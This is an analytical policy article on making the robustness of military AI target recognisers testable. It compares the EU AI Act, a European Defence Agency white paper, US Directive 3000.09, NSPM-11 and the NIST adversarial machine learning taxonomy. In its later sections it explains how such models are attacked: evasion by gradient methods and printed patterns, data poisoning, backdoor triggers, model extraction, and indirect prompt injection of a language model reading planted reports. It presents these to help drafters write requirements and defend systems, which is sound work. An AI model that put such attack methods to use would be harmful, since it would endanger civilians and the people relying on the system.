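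The white paper also contains the best reply to this argument. Regulators fix the conditions under which a civil airliner flies and rarely change them, whereas an enemy deliberately changes the conditions in which a military system must work. Test methods therefore carry over better than test results. For example, if a recogniser can still identify parked cars in a European town when they carry printed patterns, that is little evidence that it can identify lorries under netting in a forest.

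Another argument concerns companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. Vogiatzoglou expects them to develop at least two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. She doubts that a version built only to avoid the Act would be profitable. Besliu names two companies that serve both markets, Indra of Spain and HENSOLDT. Such companies could use a single set of records on training data and suppliers for both kinds of customer.

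The same overlap worries people who want fewer rules. *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024), a commentary from the US think tank CNAS, predicts that the Act will affect military innovation despite its military exclusion, because it may hamper companies whose products armed forces would later use. Applying civilian rules to weapons would presumably add to that burden. The added burden may be light, though, since Vogiatzoglou calls the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and security "very basic". If she is right, a supplier could meet them cheaply, and a military buyer would learn little from its compliance.

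Allies can also take their vocabulary from the civilian texts instead of inventing their own. The European Defence Agency adopts the civilian definition of an AI system and reports that NATO has committed itself to coherence between military and civilian AI standards. But some civilian terms have narrow meanings that leave gaps, such as "robustness" in Article 15 and "adversarial example" in the draft cybersecurity standard, so a drafter who borrows either term has to write down what it covers.

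### Arguments against borrowing

A civilian provider can plan for criminals and vandals, but an army has to expect an enemy with the means of a state. That enemy might recover a crashed aircraft, copy its recogniser and spend months designing patterns to fool it. The European Defence Agency stresses that military systems face "an intelligent and adaptive adversary". This is a strong argument against accepting civilian levels of protection, but a weaker one against keeping the structure of civilian rules, because a drafter can raise the level of knowledge and resources that the threat model assumes an attacker has. However, a test team cannot reproduce secret research that it does not know about.

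Oddly, one section of the white paper calls deception, for example by painting tanks pink, "a very remote concern" while AI still struggles with basic tasks such as driving across country without satellite navigation. It argues that developers should concentrate on those tasks first. That may be sensible for a supply vehicle, but it is poor advice for a recogniser whose only task is to tell targets from other vehicles, since deception is meant to make it fail at that task.

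Many civilian products can stop when a result is uncertain, but people may also die if a weapon does not attack. Suppose an army uses the aircraft to keep an armoured column from reaching a town. A recogniser that labelled every vehicle "uncertain" would never cause an attack on a bus, but it would let the whole column through. The European Defence Agency describes a trade-off between the interests of the mission and the safety of the system and its users. It adds in its risk annex that loose metrics can make a system unsafe, while overly strict ones can make it inefficient.

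Civilian engineers face this problem too. A scanner that misses tumours can kill patients, and a car that brakes hard for shadows on a motorway can cause crashes. Engineers limit each kind of error separately, and a military drafter can do the same. The argument counts against a requirement with a single safety limit, but not against limits in general.

Secrecy is a further obstacle. The white paper contrasts the transparency that civilian regulation requires with the military need to keep information from an opponent. Publishing a requirement can help an opponent. If it specifies patterns covering up to 5 per cent of a vehicle's surface, the opponent knows to try 10 per cent. A ministry could publish the form of the requirement, keep the figures classified and let testers with security clearance judge the results, but outsiders could not then tell whether the figures were lax. Secrecy is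 therefore a serious obstacle to public enforcement of the kind the Act provides, but hardly any obstacle to using pass levels.

The white paper's most specific argument is that repeating the whole approval process each time a model is updated could take longer than a military operation allows. In its example, the enemy covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation during the night. The model on a fighter aircraft has learned to treat vegetation as background, so it starts to miss the batteries, and the air force has to retrain it before the next day's mission. The white paper calls for new approaches, worked out with the authorities that certify military systems, and recommends a framework of "incremental qualification" with defined stages for testing each update.

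A civilian conformity assessment would take too long for a model that is retrained overnight. The authority might still be able to enforce a pass level if it approved a set of automatic tests in advance and required every retrained model to pass them before take-off. Computers can run thousands of simulated attacks overnight, but outdoor trials with printed patterns take too long to repeat. Hasty retraining on the previous day's images would also give the enemy another chance to poison the training data.

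The remaining argument comes from Recital 24, in which the EU's legislators treat international law as the proper framework for lethal force. International humanitarian law forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires attackers to take precautions. It does not limit how often a recognition system may mislabel buses that someone has covered with patterns. A lawyer assessing whether a weapon can lawfully be used needs to know how it behaves, and a robustness test would provide part of that information. International law is therefore a good reason not to make Article 15 legally binding on weapons, but it does not replace robustness testing.

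### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The white paper is an example of a voluntary transfer of civilian concepts. It came out of a September 2023 workshop with more than 200 participants. Volunteers wrote it, most of them from industry, including Airbus, Thales, MBDA, Leonardo and Indra, alongside researchers and officials from a few defence ministries. They describe it as "food for thought" that commits no member state to anything.

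Much of the white paper's content is civilian in origin. Its list of people and organisations involved in an AI system comes from an ISO standard, with additions such as "opponent", and its development process comes from civil aviation. Its recommendations include a European repository of AI risks in defence, modelled partly on the AI Act, and a group of experts to select civilian standards that suit military use. For large generative models that make decisions autonomously, it suggests rules on risk management and data "inspired" by the Act but adapted to defence. The white paper also covers weapons, and the European Defence Agency chose a drone with autonomous weapon capability as the case study for the annex on human factors.

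The paper also lists gaps in the civilian standards. Most of these standards apply to all sectors alike, and they address risks to safety but not to the mission. They make no allowance for scarce training data or frequent requalification. The section on systems that must comply with both civilian and military rules would particularly interest suppliers such as HENSOLDT, but it consists of five short notes, one of which is the question of how to train operators for military use.

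The proposed purchasing process comes closest to a testable requirement. The buyer writes technical properties into the specification. Before the critical design review, when the design is settled, the supplier assesses the risks and plans a countermeasure for each. Each risk also gets a metric, so that trials can show whether the countermeasure works. This structure is usable and ties each metric to a trial more firmly than Article 15 does. But the buyer decides whether to accept the remaining risk after seeing the results, and the process does not require a pass level to be set before the trial.

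The white paper's distinction between safety and survivability could cause problems in a contract. An appendix assigns accidental hazards to safety and intentional ones to survivability, which it explains as an aircraft's ability to avoid or withstand hostile action. A pattern designed to make the recogniser label a bus as military would not count under safety, because it is intentional, or under survivability, because it does not endanger the aircraft. A ministry that divided the work this way could leave no one responsible for the attack most dangerous to civilians.

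### What the annexes define and measure

The annex on properties in the European Defence Agency's white paper defines 45 numbered qualities of a trustworthy military AI system and suggests how to measure them. The following are the most relevant to attacks.

| Property | Definition, in brief | Suggested measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keeping the intended level of performance "under any circumstances" | Measure delays, errors and deviations, introduce errors, simulate attacks |
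| Reliability | Consistently correct behaviour and results | Five checks, one of which is "adversarial robustness" |
| Resilience | Quick recovery after an incident | Mean time to recovery |
| Data integrity | Data that nobody has altered or corrupted | Checksums, watermarks, monitoring, records of changes |
| Availability | Access for authorised users on demand | Share of time in working order |
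| AI self-protection | Features that prevent disclosure, reverse engineering and misuse | None |

The definition of robustness is broader than Article 15's because it covers attackers as well as faults. It is also impossible to verify, as is "shall withstand all attacks". The Act requires systems to be resilient against attacks, whereas a supplier could satisfy the annex's definition of "resilience" by repairing the system quickly after an attack.

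Security consists of confidentiality, data integrity and availability, the classic aims of computer security. These miss much of what is special about attacks on learned models. The annex calculates availability from the mean time to failure (MTTF) and the mean time to recovery (MTTR):

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR).

A recogniser that runs for 990 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to restore has an availability of 990/1,000, or 99 per cent. Its availability would be the same if it mislabelled patterned buses every day, because a wrong label does not count as a failure. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, changes if somebody alters the file. Under the annex, developers compute it after training, so it would also miss any poisoning that had already happened.

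The European Defence Agency risk annex describes evasion attacks, poisoning attacks and "oracle" attacks, which are roughly what the Act calls confidentiality attacks. Against poisoning, it recommends checking where data came from and removing malicious samples. Against evasion, it instructs developers to "specify the adversarial threat model". Article 15 has no such instruction, but the annex does not explain what the model should contain. The cross-references between the two annexes are also confusing, because the risk annex refers readers to explainability and reliability for evasion, and to robustness only for oracle attacks.

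A further European Defence Agency annex lists free civilian software that developers can use for the tests, such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans, both of which can generate attacks on a model. The agency's annex on standards lists 56, most of them civilian, including the ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks. It also lists 27 "regulations", but apart from the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, these are mostly strategies, reports and the names of institutions.

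Neither the properties annex nor the risk annex sets any pass levels. For 14 of the 45 properties, including predictability and autonomy, the entry for metrics is "None". As with Article 15, one explanation is the range of systems covered, here from aerial refuelling to cyber defence. The many suppliers among the authors also had little reason to propose limits that their own products might fail. A US defence guide to AI risk on the Tradewind AI website also sets no pass levels. It uses NIST's list of the traits of trustworthy AI and states that its questions are not meant as "go/no-go criteria".

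A contract that required "robustness as defined by the European Defence Agency" would therefore not set a maximum error rate. A supplier who simulated 400 attacks and counted 200 errors would have carried out the suggested measurement correctly, and the buyer could reject the weapon only by citing a limit set elsewhere.

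## What military policy texts already require

The European Defence Agency's white paper is not binding, but US weapons programmes must follow the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive covers the design, testing, purchase and use of autonomous weapons and of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed aircraft, so it would apply to the vehicle recogniser in the armed aircraft but not in a reconnaissance drone carrying the same software.

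The directive took effect in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered the department, which it now calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days. The department seems not to have published one by early December, so drafters still have to work from the 2023 text.

### What the directive assumes about the enemy

The policy section requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Paragraph 2.9.b(4) later requires the armed services to use "robust AI" in any weapon that contains AI, so that it is resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Spoofing usually means feeding a sensor or receiver false signals, such as a fake satellite navigation signal. The Department of Defense glossary defines neither spoofing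 nor adversarial attacks.

Article 15 has no equivalent of the word "adaptive", which matters because an enemy will change its methods once it sees which ones work. But the word is weaker than the researchers' term "adaptive attack", which means an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. An army that notices its lorries surviving under cut branches, and then covers more of them, is adapting even if it knows nothing about the recogniser. A supplier who had tested only against branches could therefore claim to have tested against an adaptive adversary.

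The phrase "realistic and practicable" limits what the attacker is assumed to be able to do, a limit Article 15 also lacks. Printing panels and fixing them to a bus is clearly practicable, but changing single pixels in the aircraft's camera feed probably isn't, unless the enemy has already broken into the aircraft. The directive gives no rule for deciding the cases in between. For example, an attack that needs the recogniser's parameters may look impracticable until the enemy recovers a crashed aircraft.

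The glossary's definition of "failure" is broader than either passage. It covers any loss of intended function and lists causes including coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain. A decoy such as an inflatable tank that attracts fire is therefore a cause of failure, but it might not fall under the "AI-specific vulnerabilities" of Article 15.

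Poisoning is harder to find in the directive, which never uses the word. If an enemy plants a backdoor in a supplier's pre-trained model, that counts as infiltration of the supply chain, which the directive lists as a cause of failure. But an enemy could also park oddly marked vehicles where reconnaissance aircraft will photograph them, hoping the pictures end up in the training set. That involves no infiltration, so only the catch-all phrase "other enemy countermeasures or actions" would cover it. The directive also lists these causes without saying what a developer should do about them. It repeats the department's five ethical principles for AI, and the closest thing to an instruction is the one called "traceable". That principle calls for auditable data sources, so a reviewer could cite it when asking where the photographs came from.

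### Acceptable levels of unintended engagement

The directive repeatedly requires programmes to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The Department of Defense glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Taken literally, without this qualification, the requirement would rule out every weapon, because never firing is the surest way to avoid hitting the wrong vehicle.

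Suppose testers show two recognisers 400 civilian and 400 military vehicles, some carrying printed patterns. The first recogniser labels all 800 "uncertain". The second labels 4 of the civilian vehicles and 380 of the military ones "military". The first is safer for civilians but useless for the mission, so it fails the definition. The second might pass, depending on whether 4 errors are acceptable and whether 380 correct labels are enough for the mission. Unlike Article 15, the directive makes clear that both thresholds need to be set, although it does not set them itself.

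The definition also describes an event that testers can count. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. A strike on a patterned bus would count. Counting engagements requires testing the complete weapon, because a wrong label matters only if the weapon acts on it. The definition therefore gives a drafter a better starting point for the measure than Article 15 does.

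The glossary is less helpful on attacks that fool the recogniser to protect the enemy's own forces. If netting makes the recogniser label a tank "civilian", the weapon has failed because it has lost some of its intended function. But the glossary's account of minimising failure mentions only unintended engagements explicitly, and covers missed targets only through the words "mission objectives". A drafter who wanted to limit missed targets would have to add a separate requirement.

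### "Robust according to design requirements"

Section 3 of the directive requires every weapon in its scope to go through verification and validation (checks that the system meets its specification and its users' needs) and realistic tests, both in development and in operational conditions. These requirements apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes. For AI, the tests must verify and validate that it "is robust according to design requirements".

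That phrase makes the value of the test depend on another document, the design requirements written for the individual weapon. If those requirements include the sentence about 4 of 400 civilian vehicles, the testers know what to check. If they only require 97 per cent accuracy on clean images, a recogniser can pass this part of Section 3 without being tested on a printed pattern.

If the design requirements don't mention patterns, and patterns make the recogniser label 200 of 400 civilian vehicles "military", the supplier could point out that the AI met every design requirement. A reviewer could reply that the requirements themselves broke the directive, because paragraph 2.9.b(4) calls for resilience against adversarial attacks and an AI that mislabels half the vehicles isn't resilient. The reviewer would probably win that argument with 200 errors but would find it much harder with 12, because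 the Department of Defense text gives no way to tell whether 12 errors are acceptable.

Section 3 also requires tests to confirm that the weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This addresses the need for overnight retraining that the European Defence Agency described. A tester can time the reprogramming but would not know whether six hours or six weeks counted as rapid. If the test measured only speed, a developer could also get a better result by skipping checks on the new images.

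### Where the definition of "robust AI" leads

The glossary entry for "robust AI" consists only of a reference to the department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, the Pathway expands on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum. It sets out 64 lines of effort, each assigned to an office, to develop the tools, processes and resources that the ethical principles call for.

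The Pathway is therefore mostly a work plan. Its definitions also have to apply across the whole department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Definitions that cover both target recognition and AI agents can hardly include an error rate for patterned buses. A drafter who follows the reference may learn what the department means by robustness in general, but will have to find the pass level elsewhere.

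The Pathway still appears to be in force, since GAO treats it as current guidance. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a new AI strategy that changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI", the department's name for the whole approach. The department must now use models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, and treat objectivity as a main criterion when buying models. Neither requirement concerns resistance to attack. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), citing the same audit, reports that 29 of the Pathway's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026.

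The directive's reference to the Pathway makes it more binding for weapons than for other military AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told KJZZ in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are "a memo", not a department instruction. The directive, however, requires the armed services to design weapons with robust AI "in accordance with" the Pathway. A programme manager who ignored the Pathway on the uncrewed aircraft would therefore be breaching a directive, not just disregarding advice as they would be on an office tool.

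*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, recommended that the Department of Defense adopt NIST's terms and definitions for several properties, including robustness. Military and civilian engineers would then mean the same thing by "robustness", but they would still have no limit to test against.

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a pending bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, repeats the directive's sentence on robust AI almost word for word and ties it to the Pathway "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If the bill is enacted, the department could no longer lower the legal standard by editing its own document, and it would have to keep the Pathway public. But the bill would put the directive's vague wording into law without making it more precise.

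Another clause of the same bill is tighter. It forbids an uncrewed weapon that has lost communications from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. A tester can jam the link, drive a column of vehicles past and see whether the aircraft attacks. The clause needs no numerical limit because it forbids the behaviour outright. It would also ground the invented aircraft as described, or at least stop it from attacking after losing its link, since its operator selects only an area. A rule on misrecognition under attack has to state how many errors it allows, because every learned model makes some and forbidding them altogether would ban the weapon.

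### Who has to write "concrete, testable requirements"

The directive uses the phrase "concrete, testable requirements", which is close to what engineers mean by a verifiable requirement, and it names the officials responsible. The Department of Defense text divides the work like this:

| Subject | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Testable requirements for all parts of a weapon that are not AI | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees them |
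| Testable requirements for implementing the ethical principles and the Pathway | The Under Secretary together with the Chief Digital and AI Officer |
| Policy on what "requirements" and "testability" mean for AI systems | The Chief Digital and AI Officer |
| Guidance on how to test AI in weapons | The Chief Digital and AI Officer |

The first row covers the aircraft's engine and airframe. The second covers the recogniser, but only indirectly. Nobody has an explicit duty to write testable requirements for how well the AI performs. The two officials must write testable requirements for carrying out the principles and the Pathway, which bears on robustness because it defines robust AI. The most relevant principle, "reliable", requires the safety, security and effectiveness of AI to be tested within its "explicit, well-defined uses". Neither official has to write the requirements for a particular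 aircraft. The service that develops it would presumably do that, guided by whatever the two officials had issued.

The directive tasks the Under Secretary with overseeing research priorities that include new test methods and "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy". Its drafters evidently thought that thresholds were necessary and that nobody yet knew how to set them, which was a fair view of the science in 2023. But a research priority has no deadline, and a programme that reaches testing before the research is finished has to choose its own threshold.

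In August 2025, according to GAO, the department placed the Chief Digital and AI Officer under the Under Secretary, so one of the two collaborators now reports to the other. This could speed up the writing of requirements or remove a second opinion on them.

Staff shortages are a more immediate problem. In February 2026, the division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest. Military Times reports that the council where the department's branches discuss Responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The auditors also surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, which included weapons and other tools. According to KJZZ, four answered that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. The sample is too small to reveal much about all 378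 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Even so, the answers suggest that a reviewer should not assume that a given weapon's requirements follow from the department's principles.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets AI policy for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its main purpose is faster adoption, but it also requires all AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each term. It defines robustness as a system's ability to keep up "a level of performance" in a "variety of circumstances", even in conditions it was not meant for.

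The second half of the memorandum's definition goes further than the "reliable" principle, which covers testing only within defined uses. A recogniser built for daylight and clear weather would also have to maintain some performance at dusk or in fog. But the definition sets no minimum level. A recogniser that got 95 per cent of vehicles right in sunshine and 20 per cent in fog would maintain "a level of performance" in both.

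The definition also does not mention attackers. The phrase "variety of circumstances" may cover them, but a supplier could argue that testing only for weather and sensor faults was enough. The words "adversarial attacks" appear once in the memorandum, in its definition of "AI incident response", a term that none of the published orders uses. Copying the White House definition of robustness into a contract would produce a weaker clause than copying paragraph 2.9.b(4) of the older directive.

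One sentence goes to the opposite extreme, requiring the agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. This is workable for companies, because a contract can forbid a supplier to switch off its software remotely. But for an enemy who can print patterns that fool a recogniser, the requirement amounts to "shall withstand all attacks", which no test can confirm.

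#### The order to update the directive

The memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and to stay consistent with the memorandum's general policy. The order does not mention attacks or testing.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions of levels of autonomy instead of replacing them. The key wording on robustness is elsewhere. If the department aligned its definition of "robust AI" with the memorandum and dropped the words "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" as redundant, the revised directive would lose its clearest statement on robustness. Keeping those words and adding a duty to set a pass level before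 testing would close the largest gap in the current text.

#### Consistency with civilian rules

A separate order required the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems within the same 90 days. The policy "should maximize consistency", "to the extent appropriate", with the requirements for other government systems, such as those in the budget office's memorandum M-25-21. This is close to the borrowing that the European Defence Agency's volunteers had in mind.

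The White House starts from the position that civilian rules should carry over unless there is a reason against it, whereas the AI Act starts by excluding military systems. The comparison is limited because the order covers national security systems in general, not weapons specifically, and the civilian rules it refers to are for government agencies that use AI, while Article 15 is for companies that put products on the market. The phrase "to the extent appropriate" also lets the policy's drafters decide how consistent it will be with the civilian rules.

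#### Standard test methods

The order most useful to a drafter required the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standardised methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI for national security. They had 120 days, until 3 October 2026. The methods are to include "conformity verification", which sounds much like conformity assessment in EU product law. If the methods specified how long a test team works, what it knows about the model and how it reports its results, two suppliers of vehicle recognisers could no longer pass by taking tests of different difficulty.

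It is unclear whether anyone outside government has seen the methods. The deadline applies only to their submission. Two White House officials then review them, and they are published only "where appropriate" and at suitable levels of classification. A programme office with security clearance should therefore ask for the methods before it writes its own. A small supplier, a parliament or an allied ministry may not be able to get them. The same memorandum calls for a plan that should include an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money.

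### The United Nations talks

Both US texts bind only the US government and, through contracts, its suppliers, while an international rule could apply more widely. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In September 2026 they agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. A shared definition settles which weapons a later rule would cover, but not how those weapons must perform when, for example, an enemy disguises a bus.

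The November conference in Geneva did not turn the elements into law. More than 120 countries took part and nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly, but decisions need every member's consent, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the conference allowed two more years for proposals, which may be binding or voluntary. This process will therefore not give drafters a robustness requirement before late 2028.

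Robustness may not be the negotiators' main concern. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, and limits on what else they may attack. Outlook India describes a strike that helps explain why. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators had sent it to the station, and its recognition software appears to have picked out the exact target, probably the propane tanks. As far as anyone has reported, nobody had deceived the software, so a recogniser that passed every test against printed patterns could have picked the same target.

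### The US texts against the six items

The table scores the two US texts on the elements of a testable requirement, with the earlier result for Article 15 beside them.

| Item | Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System and operating conditions | Partial. "Realistic operational environments", with limits on time and area | Weak. "A variety of circumstances", including unintended ones | Partial |
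| 2. Attacks and the attacker's means | Partial. Adaptive enemies, spoofing, decoys and supply-chain infiltration, limited to "practicable" countermeasures, but no mention of poisoning or of what the attacker knows | Weak. Attacks appear only in the definition of another term | Strong on attacks, weak on the attacker |
| 3. Measure | Partial. Unintended engagements, with no formula for a rate | None | Weak |
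| 4. Pass level | Weak. "Acceptable levels" and "sufficiently robust" | None. "A level of performance" | Weak |
| 5. Test procedure | Partial. Realistic tests are compulsory, but their length and difficulty are open | None in the text, which orders others to write methods | None |
| 6. Judge, consequence and new tests | Strong. Named officials approve certain weapons, and some changes require new tests | Weak. An annual review of the directive itself | None in this article |

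The directive does better than Article 15 on three of the six items: the measure, the test procedure, and the arrangements for judging the result and retesting. The gap is widest on the last, because a senior official can refuse to approve the aircraft even where the text gives no number. Article 15 also qualifies its measures with "where appropriate", while the 2.9.b(4) duty to resist attacks has no such qualification. A US programme therefore cannot conclude that its recogniser needs no resilience to attack, whereas a civilian provider may conclude after an assessment that a particular measure is unnecessary.

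Article 15 is still stronger on poisoning because it names the attack, which gives an inspector grounds to ask for the supplier's assessment. An American reviewer would have to justify the same request by combining the definition of failure, the traceability principle and the phrase "adversarial attacks", and the supplier could dispute each step.

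## Stating which attacks a requirement covers

Neither Article 15 nor Directive 3000.09 specifies what an attacker knows about a system, and the directive's word "practicable" is the closest either text comes to limiting what the attacker can do. A drafter who wants more precision can use the NIST taxonomy, which sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues wrote it as a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides, and it covers many more kinds of attack than the list in Article 15.

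### How NIST classifies attacks

The taxonomy describes an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Predictive AI, such as the vehicle recogniser, assigns a label or a number to an input, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. Generative systems face extra attacks because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document the model will read. If a later version of the aircraft used a language model to read intelligence reports, a planted report could redirect it, and the requirement would have to cover that attack.

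Attacks during training are forms of poisoning. Attacks on a deployed model either cause it to make mistakes, as in evasion, or extract information from it. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since the attacker corrupts the training and later gives the model an input containing the trigger.

For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals. An integrity violation makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, such as "military" for a bus. An availability breakdown denies users timely and reliable service, for example through inputs that slow the onboard computer. A privacy compromise reveals restricted information, including the model's parameters, although many contract readers would take "privacy" to mean personal data. These categories are too broad for a requirement. Making the recogniser label buses "military" and making it label tanks "civilian"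 are both integrity violations, but only the first could get bus passengers killed, so a drafter should state which mislabelling the requirement covers.

The attacker's capabilities include control of the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs that the deployed model receives, and the ability to query the model and see its answers. Another entry, "label limit", is a restriction, because the attacker can supply training examples but not choose their labels. An enemy would face this limit if it parked oddly marked vehicles where reconnaissance aircraft would photograph them, and the developer's own staff labeled the photographs. The attack can work even if the staff label the photographs correctly. NIST calls this kind of attack clean-label poisoning.

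A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to query the model. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

Each class of attack also has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, but model poisoning has three, depending on whether the attack targets availability, targets integrity or comes through the supply chain. Since June 2025, NIST has also warned on its record page for Vassilev and colleagues of an error on the page where the index of identifiers begins. A drafter who cites an identifier in a contract should therefore also quote the definition and name the edition.

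### Evasion and the defences against it

A white-box attacker can treat evasion as an optimisation problem. In projected gradient descent, a well-known method, the attacker starts from the original image and changes it in small steps:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ − α·gₖ).

The gradient gₖ shows how changing each pixel would move the model towards or away from the wrong answer the attacker wants. The step size is α, and P brings the image back within the permitted limit, D(x, x′) ≤ ε, whenever a step exceeds it. The method requires D and ε, so a test team needs that part of the threat model before it starts.

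Attackers who know less can query the model repeatedly and adjust the image according to its outputs. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Attackers can also train a substitute model, find an attack that works on it, and try that attack on the real target. This can succeed because different models tend to have similar boundaries between classes. A printed pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light, so attackers optimise it over many simulated views.

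Three kinds of defence have held up best:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.
- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. It can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the label, but only for some images. A printed panel changes a small area drastically, so it will often exceed the size for which the proof holds.
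- Formal verification proves mathematically how a network will behave. It is expensive and hard to apply to large models.

Article 15 lists "detect" as a separate task, but Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. A clause that requires the recogniser only to raise an alarm is therefore no easier to meet than one that requires it to resist the attack.

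### Poisoning and the defences against it

Targeted poisoning changes the answer only for a few chosen inputs, such as one model of bus, and Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against. Backdoors are also hard to defend against. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in face recognition, so a particular roof rack or tarpaulin might serve as a trigger on a vehicle.

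Developers can remove suspicious examples from the training data, but this works less well when the attacker has poisoned only a few. They can try to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model, but most methods for this assume the trigger is a fixed pattern. They can also train a second model to recognise models with backdoors, after training thousands of other models for it to learn from.

Some defences guarantee that a limited number of poisoned photographs cannot change a result. Suppose the developer divides the photographs into 50 separate sets, trains one recogniser on each, and takes a majority vote. For a certain bus, 40 recognisers vote "civilian" and 10 vote "military". Each poisoned photograph is in only one set and can change at most one vote, so 14 of them could at worst make the result 26 to 24, still "civilian", and a tie would take at least 15. The drawback is that each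 recogniser is trained on only a fiftieth of the data. The guarantee also depends on the recognisers having nothing else in common, and it fails if all of them start from the same poisoned pre-trained model.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker has to influence training. In the real cases they describe, including attacks on Gmail's spam filter, the attackers relied on the developers to keep updating the model with new data. Overnight retraining would give an enemy the same opportunity. After the army discovers the poisoning, poison forensics can trace it to the training examples that caused it, if someone has kept the training set.

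### Stealing information from the model

Privacy attacks can reveal individual training examples, general properties of the training data, or the model itself. An enemy who learned that few of the training photographs showed snow would know to move its lorries when there is snow on the ground. Model extraction is the most serious of these attacks for the recogniser because it gives an outsider the knowledge needed for white-box evasion.

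Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training, limits what an attacker can learn about any single example but does not protect the model's parameters. Limiting the number of queries helps against casual attackers, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined and well-funded ones can get around it. Query limits also don't help if the enemy holds the aircraft and can remove them.

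### What a buyer gives up for robustness

Making a system more resistant to attack can reduce its fairness and explainability as well as its accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing systems on all the relevant properties at once. Suppose recogniser A labels 95 per cent of vehicles correctly on ordinary images and 60 per cent under attack, B scores 90 and 75, and C scores 88 and 70. C is a bad choice because B is better on both figures. The choice between A and B depends on what the buyer values, so a requirement that sets a minimum for only one figure leaves that choice to the supplier.

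To fit a model on a small onboard computer, developers often store its parameters as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The lost precision can make the model easier to attack. The requirement should therefore apply to the version installed on the aircraft, even if the supplier has better results for the original.

### What the taxonomy does not settle

NIST AI 100-2 is voluntary, and it does not cover conventional cyberattacks or failures that occur without an attacker. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. It also sets no test, and Vassilev and colleagues say the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so researchers' results often cannot be compared. Nobody could therefore check a supplier's claim that a recogniser was "compliant with NIST AI 100-2".

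The defences they describe mostly rest on experience instead of proof, and a new attack may defeat them. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. According to the institute, the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. A threat model should therefore carry a date and the name of the office responsible for updating it.

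Procurement can make voluntary documents binding. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US acquisition rules require contractors to implement. A defence ministry could make the taxonomy's definitions binding in the same way, but it would have to add the limits itself.

### From vocabulary to controls

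NIST has since begun to connect the taxonomy to SP 800-53 through "overlays", which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular use. Its January outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) matches controls to attack identifiers, for example linking threat modelling to evasion, data poisoning and supply-chain attacks.

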